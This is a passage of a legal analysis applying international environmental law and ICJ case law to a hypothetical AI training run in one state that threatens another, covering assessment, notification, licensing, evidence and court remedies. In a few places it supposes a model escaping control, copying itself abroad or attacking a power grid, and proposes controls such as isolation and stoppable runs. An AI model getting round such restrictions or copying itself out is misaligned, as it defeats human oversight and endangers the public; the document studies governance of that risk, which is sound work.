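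Argentina argued that breaching the procedural duties automatically meant breaching the duty to protect the river. The Court said the two kinds of duty are linked but that a state answers for each separately. State B could therefore win a case about a missing assessment or a late notice without showing that the training run had harmed anyone.

A state that sues over a risky plant might not win much. The Court refused to order Uruguay to dismantle the mill, because Uruguay had been free to build it once talks with Argentina ended and had broken no substantive duty. For the same reason, it rejected compensation for alleged losses in tourism and farming. It also refused to order guarantees of future compliance, since it presumes that a state will act in good faith after losing. The mill kept operating, and Uruguay had to continue monitoring it.

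This result was partly due to timing. The Court saw no reason to order Uruguay to stop its procedural breaches because they had ended in February 2006, four years before the judgment. If the Court ruled while the training run was still going and State A still had no assessment, State B could ask the Court to order State A to carry one out.

### The 2015 judgment puts the duties in order

LatinNews' *Pointers* (2015) describes two lawsuits between Costa Rica and Nicaragua that gave the International Court of Justice a chance to clarify these duties. Costa Rica sued in 2010, alleging that Nicaragua had sent troops into its territory and damaged protected land there. Nicaragua sued in 2011 over a 160-kilometre road that Costa Rica was building along the San Juan River. The Court decided both cases together in *Certain Activities carried out by Nicaragua in the Border Area* (2015).

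The customary duties apply in sequence. Before starting an activity that could harm another state's environment, a state must find out whether it carries a risk of significant cross-border harm. If it does, the state must make a full impact assessment. If the assessment confirms the risk, the state must notify the other state and consult it in good faith, where this is necessary to decide how to prevent or reduce the harm.

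The Court also said that the principle behind the assessment duty is not limited to industrial activities, although the 2010 judgment had used the word "industrial". State A can therefore no longer escape the duty by arguing that a training run isn't industrial, but it can still argue that the duty protects only the environment.

The International Court of Justice found that Nicaragua's dredging of the San Juan River did not carry a risk of significant harm to Costa Rica, so Nicaragua had no customary duty to assess its environmental impact or notify Costa Rica. The dredging broke no environmental duty, but Nicaragua had violated Costa Rica's sovereignty and an earlier order for provisional measures. *Certain Activities Carried Out by Nicaragua in the Border Area* (2018) set the compensation Nicaragua owed for damage on Costa Rican territory.

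Costa Rica lost the dispute over its road because it should have made an assessment before building, given the road's length and closeness to the river, and its studies came too late. It argued that an emergency caused by Nicaragua's incursion excused it from the assessment. The Court was not persuaded, partly because the road would take years to finish. A host state that says it cannot pause for an assessment because a rival is about to overtake it in AI should expect similar scepticism.

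But Nicaragua could not prove that the road had done it significant harm, so the Court found that Costa Rica had broken no substantive duty, and the only remedy was again a declaration of the procedural breach. The Court did not decide whether Costa Rica should also have notified Nicaragua, because that duty depended on an assessment Costa Rica had never made.

This sequence would help State B at the start but less later on. If the duty covers AI at all, State A should have made an assessment before the run began, because the laboratory's own tests point to a significant risk. But State A carries out or supervises that assessment itself, and if it does so carelessly and finds no risk, it never has to notify State B. State B would then have to challenge the quality of an assessment it may not have seen.

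### Which rules came from the treaty?

State B has no river treaty with State A, so it can use only the rules that also exist in customary law:

| Rule | River treaty | Customary law |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate private operators and enforce the rules | Yes | Yes, as part of the duty to prevent harm |
| Assess the impact before going ahead | Yes | Yes, stated in 2010 and applied in 2015 |
| Include particular contents in the assessment | Not specified | Not specified |
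| Inform a joint commission and follow fixed time limits | Yes | No |
| Notify and consult the neighbour | Yes, unless the commission clears the plan | Yes, if the assessment confirms a significant risk and consultation is needed to deal with it |
| Hold off while talks continue | Yes | Not decided |
| Hold off until a court rules | No | Not decided |

State B should rely on the 2015 judgment for the duty to notify, because the breach found in 2010 was of the treaty's procedural rules. The 2010 judgment also explains why the neighbouring state needs early notice, and that explanation makes just as much sense without a treaty.

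State B would gain most from the rule that a state must hold off on a project during negotiations over it. The Court derived this rule from the purpose of the 1975 treaty and stressed that close cooperation is especially important for a shared river. State A could argue that it shares no such resource with State B. However, the Court also relied on good faith, which governs cooperation between states generally. Uruguay had conceded that international law bars a state from carrying out a disputed project during negotiations, and contested only whether this covered preparatory work. That concession does not bind State A, but State B could cite it as one government's view of the general law, taken even though a narrower view would have helped that government's case.

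## What would the host state of a dangerous training run have to do?

The *Pulp Mills* judgment confirmed that a host state must take care, but it left Uruguay to decide what its impact assessment should contain. Articles 3 to 17 of the prevention articles set out more detailed duties, from finding out that a risky project exists to warning other countries when something goes wrong. If these duties apply to AI, State A had to meet most of them before the laboratory started training.

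Whether any of this applies to AI is still unsettled. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, says only that international law "arguably" requires states to exercise care when they allow AI agents to be developed on their territory.

Article 3 requires State A to take all appropriate measures to prevent significant harm abroad "or at any event to minimize the risk", which the International Law Commission explains as reducing the possibility of harm to the lowest point. Switzerland admitted falling short of this kind of duty after an accident at the Swiss company Sandoz polluted the Rhine in 1986, acknowledging that it had not regulated its pharmaceutical industry diligently enough. State B would make much the same complaint about State A, but before any damage had occurred.

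### How much care does an ultrahazardous activity need?

The Commission's commentary says that ultrahazardous activities require "a much higher standard of care" in designing policies and much more vigour in enforcing them, but it doesn't specify how much more care or vigour is required.

The best judicial support is *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), an advisory opinion by the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. A company may mine the international seabed only if a state sponsors it. The Chamber held that the sponsoring state must "exercise best possible efforts" and meet a stricter standard for riskier activities. Exploring for minerals is riskier than prospecting, and mining them is riskier still. A regulator could rank AI projects in a similar way, with a small experimental model at the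 bottom and a large model that uses tools on the open internet during training near the top.

The Chamber also held that a sponsor must act on "plausible indications of potential risks" even when the scientific evidence is insufficient. A laboratory's own estimate of 1% is surely a plausible indication. The Chamber quoted the Commission's commentary on Article 3 to explain due diligence, so a tribunal has endorsed that part of the 2001 text. The weakness for State B is that the Chamber was interpreting a treaty in which sponsoring states had accepted a responsibility "to ensure" that their contractors obey the rules, and State A has made no such promise about AI laboratories.

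A poorer State A might ask for a lower standard. The Commission would take its economic level into account, though it expects every government to monitor hazardous activities on its territory. The Seabed Disputes Chamber was stricter, holding that the general duties apply equally to rich and poor sponsors, because otherwise companies would seek out sponsors "of convenience" with light regulation. AI companies can also choose where to put a data centre, so the same worry applies. Money should be less of an obstacle than expertise, since the Commission expects the operator to bear the costs of prevention to the extent that it is responsible for the operation. State A could charge the laboratory for inspectors it could not otherwise afford.

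The standard also rises over time. Rules that were good enough when models only answered questions may be inadequate for models that operate computers for days unsupervised. State A can't excuse inaction by saying its old laws gave it no power to act. The arbitrators in the *Alabama* case criticised Britain for overlooking a neutral state's obligation to amend its laws when they were insufficient.

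### Finding the run and licensing it

The duty under Article 3 includes looking for risky activities, because a government cannot regulate a training run it doesn't know about. The duty continues for as long as such activities are possible. The Commission suggests some outward signs of danger, such as a factory's energy source, its distance from the border and the presence of listed substances.

For AI, the obvious sign is the amount of computation, which a laboratory can estimate before training starts. *From Compute to Coercion*, a paper on the covert use of AI in hostile influence and cyber operations, proposes that states carry out their duties partly through the companies that rent out computing power. These companies could identify their customers, keep records, report certain high-risk activity and suspend access. The same checks would help State A find a dangerous training run, but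 they would miss a laboratory that owns its data centre, so State A would also have to require laboratories to report large runs themselves.

Computation is a crude measure of danger because better methods let developers build an equally capable model with less computation. ICT4Peace (2026) proposes binding international rules for extreme risks, including loss of control, that would apply only above "a compute-and-capability threshold". The proposal is based on the rules that governments agreed after 2008 for banks whose failure could endanger the whole financial system. Adding capability makes sense, but nobody can measure a model's capabilities until at least part of the training is done. State A would need the computing threshold to identify the run at the start and capability tests to decide how strictly to treat it later.

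Under Article 6, State A must require permission from a public authority before a hazardous activity begins, though it can choose the form that permission takes. The laboratory needs new permission for any major change that may increase the risk. The Commission's examples include extra production capacity and large-scale use of new technology. For a training run, doubling the planned computation or connecting the model to the internet would probably count as major changes.

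A licence for State A's laboratory could reasonably contain at least these conditions:

- Evaluators from outside the company test the model before the riskiest stage and at fixed points during training.
- The laboratory keeps the model isolated from outside networks unless the regulator agrees otherwise, and protects it against theft.
- Staff report any attempt by the model to get around its restrictions.
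- The regulator can order the laboratory to stop the run at any hour, and the two have practised doing so.

The articles mention none of this, since the Commission was not thinking about AI. But Article 6 requires a state to act when an operator breaks the terms of its authorisation, if necessary by withdrawing it, and withdrawal would have little effect if State A's officials had no way to stop the computers. Article 5 requires State A to monitor the laboratory, though State A does not have to run it.

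When a state first adopts the articles, Article 6 requires it to extend its licensing to activities already under way, but lets it decide whether they must stop while their applications are pending. If State A introduced licensing in week four, it could let the laboratory continue training until the regulator reached a decision. This gap matters more for a training run than for a chemical plant, because a five-month run might be over by then.

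### Assessing a model that does not exist yet

Article 7 requires State A to base its decision on an assessment of the possible harm abroad. Like the customary duty to assess, it leaves the details to national law, but the commentary is stricter on two points. The assessment must cover harm to people, property and the environment in other countries. The operator normally writes it, but the Commission presumes that the government will designate an authority to evaluate it and will "accept responsibility for the conclusions". Under that reading, State A could not rely on the laboratory's report without evaluating it.

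State A could take a fuller template from the Espoo Convention, even if it has not joined. The convention requires an assessment to cover nine items, including reasonable alternatives, such as not going ahead, the methods and assumptions behind any predictions, and gaps in knowledge. If State A applied these requirements to the training run, the laboratory would have to explain how it arrived at 1%, what its tests could not detect, and whether a smaller model would serve the same purpose.

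A laboratory cannot predict a model's behaviour from its training plans the way an engineer can largely predict a pulp mill's discharges from its design. An assessment made before the run has to rely on earlier or smaller models, which may lack the abilities that make the new one dangerous. One assessment at the start would therefore not be enough. A careful State A would approve the run in stages and require new tests before each stage.

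State B might also want State A to assess all the laboratory's planned runs together. According to a University of Auckland analysis of the 2025 climate opinion, states must assess cumulative effects, and even an activity "insignificant in isolation" can engage the duty to prevent harm. The comparison is imperfect because emissions from different sources accumulate in the same atmosphere, while each training run is a separate chance of an accident.

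### Could a published safety report count as an impact assessment?

Many AI laboratories publish safety reports that describe how they tested a model and what they found. In most cases, State A could not satisfy Article 7's assessment requirement by pointing to one of these reports.

The first problem is that laboratories usually publish these reports when they release a model, but State A needs an assessment before it authorises the training. By the time of release, the accident that State B fears could already have happened. A report may also cover misuse by customers in detail but include little about what the model could do to a foreign hospital while still in training.

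Outsiders also find the reports hard to check. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that many laboratories disclose too little about their safety measures, testing procedures and governance for anyone to verify their claims. It proposes fuller safety documentation, borrowing from nuclear energy, aviation software, cybersecurity and healthcare. Some governments have passed disclosure rules since then, so the criticism may be less true now, but a disclosure rule does not by itself require a government to check what companies publish.

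Even so, a safety report could be a large part of a proper assessment. If the laboratory gave State A a full version before training, including results too sensitive to publish, and a competent authority tested the claims and adopted the conclusions, State B would have little reason to object that the laboratory had written the first draft. The Commission expects operators to do most of the assessment work.

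### Notifying State B, and waiting for a reply

If the assessment shows a risk of significant harm abroad, Article 8 requires State A to notify State B in good time and send it the assessment and the available technical information behind it. That information includes raw data, State A's own analysis, and any relevant data that become available later. State A must wait up to six months for State B's reply before deciding whether to authorise the run.

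The maximum wait of six months is longer than the training run. State A would call this absurd, since the model might be out of date before training began. The Commission probably had slower projects in mind, such as factories and dams. But a short run can still be dangerous, and the laboratory's haste doesn't justify giving State B less time to protect its people. Six months is only the maximum, so two governments that expected many such notices could agree in advance to reply within, say, 30 days.

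In the invented case State A never notified anyone, so State B would use Article 11. It would proceed like this:

1. State B asks State A to apply Article 8 and documents its reasons. It needs reasonable grounds, meaning more than "a vague and unsubstantiated apprehension".
2. If State A thinks it has no duty to notify, it explains why, also with documents, within a reasonable time.
3. If State B is not satisfied, it can require prompt consultations.
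4. During the consultations, State B can ask State A to reduce the risk and, where appropriate, to suspend the activity for a reasonable period.

State B's evidence should pass the first step easily, but State B has little time. If State A takes four weeks to answer the request made in week three, and the two governments then talk for six weeks, the talks will end in week 13 of about 22. By then the run will be more than half finished unless State A has suspended it.

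Suspension is therefore the most valuable measure in the articles for State B. State A could dispute whether it is "appropriate", but would struggle to argue that it is impractical, because the laboratory could later resume training from its last saved copy of the model. The laboratory would lose time and money, and perhaps its lead over a competitor.

### Consultations without a veto

Article 9 requires the two states to consult if either asks, to agree on a timetable at the start and to look for an acceptable solution. These consultations "must not be mere formalities", a phrase the Commission quotes from the award in the *Lake Lanoux* arbitration between France and Spain over a shared water system.

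Article 10 lists factors for the two states to weigh, without ranking them. State A would stress the model's economic and scientific value and quote the commentary's view that preventive measures should not cost so much that the activity stops being economically viable. State B would stress the degree of risk and point out that mass deaths cannot be repaired. It would also ask whether the laboratory could get similar results by other means, perhaps by training the model without internet access.

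Two of the factors could weaken State B's complaint. One is the standard it applies to similar activities at home. If State B lets its own laboratories carry out equally dangerous runs without a licence, State A has a very good answer to the complaint. The other is whether State B will contribute to the cost of prevention. Offering to pay for a team of outside evaluators would strengthen its position, and might also be the quickest way to get them into the laboratory.

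If the talks fail, State A may go ahead, as long as it takes State B's interests into account. The Commission worried that a threatened state could otherwise block any project by refusing to agree. That worry is sensible for ordinary industry, since most factories carry some risk and their neighbours can always find a reason to object. It is harder to accept when a project carries a 1% chance of mass death and the people who would die have no say in State A's politics.

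If talks fail, Article 9 preserves State B's rights, and State A's duty under Article 3 continues. State B should therefore argue that no careful government would license this run with these safeguards, rather than that State A lacked State B's permission. If the laboratory could not reduce the danger to a tolerable level, due diligence might require State A to refuse the licence. But the articles don't say what level is tolerable, and State A will have its own view.

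### What may State A keep secret?

Article 14 lets a host state withhold information that is vital to its national security or to protecting industrial secrets, or that concerns intellectual property. For an advanced AI project, this exception could cover nearly everything State B wants to see. The trained model is extremely valuable, competitors would want to know how the laboratory made it, and test results on hacking may interest State A's intelligence services.

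The Commission called this a narrow exception. State A must still cooperate in good faith and provide as much information as possible, including a general description of the risk and the type and extent of the harm. It could therefore keep the model and its code secret but still tell State B what kind of accident the laboratory fears, how likely it is, which foreign systems would be most exposed and what safeguards are in place.

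Some secrecy would also protect State B, because a detailed account of how the model might attack a power grid would help criminals. Experts whom both governments trust could sensibly inspect the laboratory and report only their conclusions. Article 4 gives this some support, since it directs states to seek help from competent international organisations where necessary, but no organisation yet inspects training runs as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear reactors. Without one, State A largely decides for itself what is vital, unless State B can obtain fact-finding under Article 19.

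Article 13 would also require State A to inform the people who might be affected, including those in State B, and find out what they think. The same exception limits what State A must tell them.

### Preparing for an accident

Article 12 requires the two governments to keep exchanging relevant information during the run, and afterwards if danger remains. A finished model is still on the laboratory's computers, so this duty might last well beyond the five months.

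Article 16 requires contingency plans, made together with the threatened state where appropriate. The commentary mentions early warning systems, staff training and national points of contact. For AI, a plan might cover how to disconnect the data centre, whom to call in each threatened country, and what signs of intrusion foreign hospitals and electricity companies should look for. State B can help with the plan because it knows better than State A which of its own systems are old or badly protected.

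In an emergency, Article 17 requires State A to notify State B immediately and by the fastest means available. For AI, *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, suggests a reporting window of about 72 hours and a common definition of a critical incident that includes "a significant loss of control". Three days may be reasonable for a written report, but it is too long for a first warning if a model is already copying itself abroad. State A should not cite secrecy to delay that warning, because the Commission described Article 14, the secrecy provision, as an exception to Articles 8, 12 and 13, and did not mention Article 17.

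State A can only pass on what the laboratory tells it. OpenAI told the Australian agency about the Medicare incident at least four weeks after recording it. To comply with Article 17, a government would have to make laboratories report much faster, and to officials who can contact a foreign government at once.

The United States and China have taken a step towards this. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to ‘super intelligence’ dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the two had agreed on a dialogue, and on 25 September the American government also announced a channel for AI incidents. Such a channel is close to the national contact points in the Commission's commentary, but it would not satisfy Article 8, which requires notice before a risky activity starts. It also connects only two countries, so a State B anywhere else would still have to find out about the activity for itself.

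### Do existing AI laws meet these duties?

The European Union's AI Act comes closest. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 calculations poses a systemic risk, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold or of learning that it will. The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission can demand documents, carry out its own evaluations and have a model restricted or withdrawn from the market. But the Act doesn't require a licence to train, and it generally excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, which is when State B fears an accident. The Commission's power to have a model withdrawn from the market is also different from a power to stop a training run.

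In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have passed AI laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act sets a reporting deadline of 72 hours. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

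If State A had laws like these, it could show that it had identified its riskiest developers and made them write down their precautions, but not that it had authorised the run or evaluated the assessment. Neither law appears to require officials to warn another country. State B could fairly say that disclosure rules still let the company make the main decision, which is whether to start training.

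The federal government has relied on a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Many laboratories had no outside auditor before, and a company that kept these promises would be safer.

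The accord would still be weak evidence of a government's diligence, for reasons that the Seabed Disputes Chamber gave in 2011. The Chamber held that a sponsoring state cannot meet its obligations by signing a contract with the mining company, because it needs laws, regulations and administrative measures. It explained that a contract may not be public, so others would find it hard to verify that the state had done its part, and that only the company could invoke the contract against the state. An accord without legal force is weaker than a contract. The Chamber relied on treaty wording that expressly requires laws and regulations, as State A could point out, but the *Pulp Mills* judgment also required rules and vigilance in enforcing them, and a government can't enforce a promise that isn't binding.

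State A might also point to the framework that the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, released for enterprises that develop or use AI, which AusNCP's *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) describes. The Commission expects states to put accepted international standards into their laws, so guidance like this could supply some of the content. But "due diligence" in the OECD's title means the care a company should take in managing its own risks, while State A's duty is to make the company take that care.

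### Which of these duties bind State A today?

State B has to separate the duties that custom supports from those that only the Commission has proposed:

| Duty | Articles | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| Take care, regulate companies and enforce the rules | 3, 5 | Custom |
| Require authorisation before the activity starts | 6 | Probably part of due diligence; Pemmaraju treats it as custom |
| Find out whether there is a risk, and assess it | 3, 7 | Custom, but with no fixed contents |
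| Notify and consult in good faith | 8, 9 | Custom where the assessment confirms a significant risk and talks are needed to deal with it |
| Wait up to six months for a reply | 8 | Proposal |
| Weigh the listed factors | 10 | Proposal, though good faith requires some weighing |
| Suspend the activity on request during talks | 11 | Proposal |
| Inform the public and ask for its views | 13 | Proposal, though several treaties require it |
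| Prepare contingency plans | 16 | Mostly treaty law |
| Warn of an emergency | 17 | Strong support in custom, from *Corfu Channel* and many treaties |

Even the rows marked as custom help State B only if the duty to prevent harm covers AI at all.

State B most urgently needs the waiting period and the suspension, but these have the weakest legal basis. Still, if State A refused to pause for even a week while the two governments discussed a risk of mass death, State B could argue that State A was treating the talks as a formality and so breaching its customary duty to consult in good faith.

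State A has a similar problem with secrecy. If it insists that the articles are only a draft, it can't rely on Article 14's secrecy exception as binding law either. It would have to show that custom also lets a host state withhold such information, or accept the exception along with the duty to provide as much information as possible.

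## Can a breach be proved, and a court act, before any harm happens?

State A may have skipped every precaution in the prevention articles, but in week three the training run has harmed nobody. State A's lawyers will argue that State B has no claim yet. They can cite Article 14(3) of the responsibility articles in the Convention on Biological Diversity compilation, under which a breach of a duty to prevent a given event "occurs when the event occurs".

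The International Court of Justice applied the rule in 2007, in Bosnia's case against Serbia over the Srebrenica massacre. Serbia's duty to act arose as soon as it learned, or should have learned, of a serious risk of genocide. But the Court said Serbia would not have been responsible for doing nothing if no genocide had followed. Under the same rule, State B would have no case until people had died. If the laboratory's estimate is right, State A could be completely careless and still have a 99% chance of never breaking the law.

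### Is carelessness enough for a breach?

Plakokefalos (2013), in *Prevention Obligations in International Environmental Law*, distinguishes duties to make an effort from duties to achieve a result. He puts the no-harm principle among the duties of effort, because modern technology involves too many unforeseeable factors for a state to guarantee that nothing will go wrong. A state can breach a duty of effort simply by failing to make the effort. He also points out that the articles on state responsibility do not make damage a general condition of responsibility. In 2011, the Seabed Disputes Chamber similarly concluded that a sponsoring state that neglects its duties commits a wrongful act even if no damage follows, and that customary law determines the consequences.

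State B can also rely on Article 3 of the prevention articles, which covers minimising the risk of harm as well as preventing it. Even if the harm never happens, the risk is unnecessarily high from the day the laboratory starts training without safeguards. Article 14(3) therefore suits the duty to prevent harm better than the duty to minimise risk. State B can also cite the Court's warning not to treat the duty to prevent genocide as a model. These are good arguments, but no international court appears to have found a breach of the general duty to prevent harm where no harm had occurred.

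State A might add that a half-finished training run is only preparation. In the *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* case (1997), Czechoslovakia had spent almost a year building works on its own territory to divert the Danube. The Court held that the breach came only when Czechoslovakia dammed the river, because until then it could have abandoned the plan. The laboratory can also abandon its training run. But this argument doesn't cover precautions required before training began. If State A had to assess the danger by then and didn't, it was in breach on the first day of training.

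### The easiest breaches to establish

State B should therefore start with the duties to assess and to notify. Plakokefalos regards these duties both as parts of due diligence and as separate rules. As separate rules, they require a completed study or a notice sent to the neighbour, so a state can break them without anyone being hurt. Argentina sued Uruguay before either pulp mill was operating, and Ireland brought claims against the United Kingdom over a nuclear fuel plant that had done no damage.

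State A's failure to assess the risk is a stronger complaint than its failure to notify, since a missing assessment was enough on its own for the Court to find against Costa Rica in 2015. State A could argue that it never had a duty to notify, because no assessment had confirmed the risk. State B would reply that State A can't benefit from failing to look, but the Court left that point undecided.

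A general complaint of carelessness is harder to win because the judges would have to decide how much care was enough. This would be easy if State A had no rules for AI. But if State A had licensed the laboratory, inspected it twice and accepted the 1% risk, the judges would be reviewing a technical decision in a field without agreed standards.

State B would not have to show that better regulation would certainly have removed the danger. According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007), it was enough that Serbia had the means to try to prevent the genocide and "manifestly refrained from using them". A government that can order a data centre on its own soil to shut down has the means to try to prevent the danger.

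### Who has to prove what?

State B has to prove the facts it relies on, and in *Pulp Mills* the Court refused to reverse that burden on precautionary grounds. If the alleged breach is a missing assessment, State B has to prove that something did not happen. The Court addressed this difficulty in *Diallo* (2010), a case about a businessman whom the Democratic Republic of the Congo had expelled, observing that a public authority can usually produce documents to show that it followed the proper procedure. In 2015 the Court noted that Costa Rica had produced no evidence of the preliminary assessment it claimed to have made of its road. State A would likewise need to produce a dated record of its assessment.

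The Court has no single standard of proof. In 2007 it required "fully conclusive" evidence that Serbia had committed genocide, but only a high level of certainty, appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation, that Serbia had failed to prevent genocide. Judges will ask for less evidence of neglect than of attack, which gives State B a practical reason to accuse State A of neglect.

The International Court of Justice's *The Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949) shows how much the choice of accusation can matter. Britain alleged that Albania had laid the mines, had let two Yugoslav warships lay them, or at least had known about them. Britain hardly tried to prove that Albania had laid them. To prove collusion with Yugoslavia, it called a naval officer named Kovacic, who said he had seen mines being loaded onto two Yugoslav ships a few days before the explosions. Without deciding whether he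 was telling the truth, the Court found his evidence insufficient and said that so grave a charge needed more certainty. Britain won on its allegation that Albania had known about the mines.

### How Britain proved what Albania knew

The International Court of Justice held that a state does not necessarily know about everything that happens on its territory, and that control of the territory doesn't by itself shift the burden of proof. But a foreign victim often can't get direct evidence from territory another state controls, so the Court allowed "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence", provided the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt.

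The Court relied on two groups of facts, the first of which concerned Albania's behaviour. Its forces had watched the channel closely for months and had fired towards British cruisers in May 1946. After the minefield was discovered, the government complained to the UN about the British navy, but it did not protest against whoever had mined its waters or open an investigation.

The second group concerned what lookouts on the coast could have seen. The minelayers must have passed within about 500 metres of the shore and spent at least two hours there. The Court sent experts to the spot, and on a moonless night in January 1949 they ran a test with a blacked-out motor ship. Observers at one of the lookout posts heard its engine from 1,800 metres away and saw it clearly. The Court concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge.

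*Corfu Channel Case*, an editorial comment on the judgment, said that the Court's approach had "the practical effect of shifting the burden of proof". That seems a little overstated. Albania's lack of a convincing explanation did count against it, but only after Britain had built a detailed case and the Court's own experts had tested it.

In the hypothetical case, State B has already told State A about the risk, so State B would need to rely on inference only if the training run were secret.

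### What could State B learn about a secret run?

A large training run is hard to hide completely. Satellites can photograph the building and its cooling equipment, and State B may find out how many chips the company bought and how much electricity it uses. But these facts would look much the same if the company were running existing models for its customers, so they do not lead "logically to a single conclusion", in the words of the International Court of Justice in *Corfu Channel* (1949). They also provide no evidence about the risk of losing control. *Corfu Channel* is a limited precedent here because it was obvious that there had been mines, and Britain used inference only to show who knew about them.

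State B would need testimony from someone inside the laboratory, or the test results themselves. Kovacic's evidence shows the risk of relying on a single witness. The Court treated what other people had told him as mere allegation, and it could treat the evidence of an engineer who had only heard colleagues discuss worrying tests the same way. Copies of the test reports would be far better evidence.

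State B might have obtained those copies unlawfully, by hacking or bribery. Britain had a similar difficulty in 1949 because its navy had swept the mines from Albanian waters without permission. The Court held that the sweep violated Albania's sovereignty but still relied on the mines the navy had found. State B could cite that ruling if State A objected to stolen documents, but it should expect State A to accuse it of a breach of its own and to question whether the documents are genuine.

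State B could also ask State A, using the Article 11 procedure. The Court said in 1949 that a state cannot avoid a request for an explanation by replying that it does not know what happened. A vague or false answer from State A could become evidence in a later case.

Courts have been reluctant to punish secrecy. In *Corfu Channel*, Britain refused to produce certain naval orders, and the Court drew no conclusion from the refusal. In the Bosnian case, Serbia withheld parts of its defence council's papers. Vice-President Al-Khasawneh said in his dissent that the Court should have sought access to those papers, and that Serbia's refusal should at least have led to "more liberal recourse" to other evidence (International Court of Justice). The majority did not follow his approach, which would suit State B well because the developer holds nearly all the important evidence about an AI system.

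State B would not have to prove what anyone at the laboratory intended. Nuno Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, argues that AI strengthens the case for objective standards such as foreseeability, because even a system's designers may be unable to explain its behaviour. He is writing about AI tools that states use in cyber operations, but his reasoning applies at least as well to a duty of care, which depends on what State A should have foreseen.

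### Can State B find a court?

None of this evidence matters in court unless State A has agreed to be sued. Fewer than 80 of the UN's 193 members have made a general declaration accepting the International Court's jurisdiction. The United States and China, perhaps the two countries where a dangerous run is most likely, are not among them, so State B could not sue either under a general declaration. The United States withdrew its declaration in the mid-1980s, after the Court decided that it could hear Nicaragua's case. The People's Republic of China told the UN in 1972 that it did not recognise its predecessor's declaration, and it has not made its own.

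Even if State A has made a declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction, State B should check whether the conditions allow it to sue in time. The United Kingdom's declaration, for example, excludes any dispute that the other state did not notify to it in writing at least six months before suing, which is longer than the training run. It also excludes suits by a state whose own declaration is less than twelve months old, so a government that thinks it may one day need the Court should make its declaration now.

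State B must also tell State A what its legal complaint is before suing. In 2014 the Marshall Islands sued the United Kingdom, India and Pakistan for failing to negotiate nuclear disarmament. The Court dismissed all three cases in 2016 because it found that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands applied, since the three governments could not have known that it was accusing them of a breach. In the British case the judges split eight to eight, and the president's casting vote decided it. State B's objection in week three should therefore say which duties under international law State A is breaching.

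Treaties offer some other routes, none of them a good fit:

- The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea provides for compulsory settlement of many disputes, and China has joined it though the United States has not. State B would have to show a threat to the marine environment, so it could use this route only for an unusual AI accident, such as one involving offshore oil platforms.
- The Biological Weapons Convention lets a state complain to the Security Council, where the United States, China and three other members have a veto. The convention is also about weapons, which the laboratory is not making.
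- Older treaties of friendship and commerce sometimes let either state go to the International Court. Nicaragua used one against the United States, but such a treaty covers only disputes about its own terms.

The two governments could instead agree on arbitration. State A might prefer this because arbitrators can sit in private and protect the laboratory's secrets. But State A has little reason to agree if it expects to win by waiting.

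### Asking for an advisory opinion

State B could avoid needing State A's consent by persuading the UN General Assembly to ask the International Court for an advisory opinion. The request would need a majority of the states voting. The question would probably have to be general, such as what international law requires of states that host AI training that risks mass casualties. If the request looked like a way to decide the dispute between the two states without State A's consent, State A could ask the Court to decline it, though the Court rarely declines requests.

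The climate opinion took almost 28 months from request to delivery. In 1988 the Court took only eight weeks to answer a question about American plans to close the Palestinian mission to the UN, but that was a narrow question about one treaty. The first judicial opinion on dangerous AI would attract submissions from dozens of governments. Even a quick opinion would not order State A to stop the run. It would mainly help in later disputes, because it could settle whether the duty to prevent harm covers AI.

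### The fact-finding commission in Article 19

The International Law Commission expected that some disputes would never reach a court. Under Article 19 of the prevention articles, the states first try to agree on a peaceful way to settle the dispute. If they haven't agreed within six months, either can require an impartial fact-finding commission. Each state names one member, and those two choose a chair from a third country. A state can't block the process by refusing to take part, because after three months the other may ask the UN Secretary-General to appoint a single person to serve as the commission.

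The timetable is too slow for a five-month training run. If the dispute began in week three, State B could not request the commission until about week 29, seven weeks after the training had ended. State A could then delay the commission's formation until week 42 by not naming a member. Article 19 gives the commission no express right to enter the laboratory or see its records, and the two states need only consider the commission's findings in good faith. Article 19 would bind State A only if that state had accepted the articles as a treaty.

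The Espoo Convention on environmental assessments has a similar procedure, which states had used only once when Plakokefalos wrote. In that case, Romania complained that Ukraine should have notified it about a shipping canal in the Danube delta. In 2006 an inquiry commission identified possible harm in six areas, which meant that Ukraine should have notified Romania. Ukraine promised an assessment but does not seem to have revisited what it had already done.

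For AI, two governments could agree in advance on a much faster version, with named experts on call and access to the laboratory within days. The experts would be better than judges at working out whether the 1% estimate is sound.

### What must State B show to get an urgent order?

*Pulp Mills* took almost four years to reach judgment, so State B's only realistic hope of help from a court during the run is provisional measures, which are binding orders that protect rights until the court decides the case. The International Court's power to make them comes from Article 41 of its Statute, and it confirmed in *LaGrand* (2001) that states must obey them. It now applies these tests:

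1. The Court must appear, at first sight, to have jurisdiction over the dispute.
2. The rights that the applicant claims must be plausible.
3. The measures it requests must have a link to those rights.
4. There must be a real and imminent risk of irreparable prejudice to those rights before the final judgment.

The Court gives these requests priority. In 2022 it ordered Russia to suspend its military operations in Ukraine 18 days after Ukraine applied.

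Four earlier requests give State B some idea of its chances:

| Request | Feared harm | Time to decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia and New Zealand against France, 1973 | Radioactive fallout from nuclear tests in the Pacific | About 6 weeks | France should avoid tests that deposit fallout on their territory |
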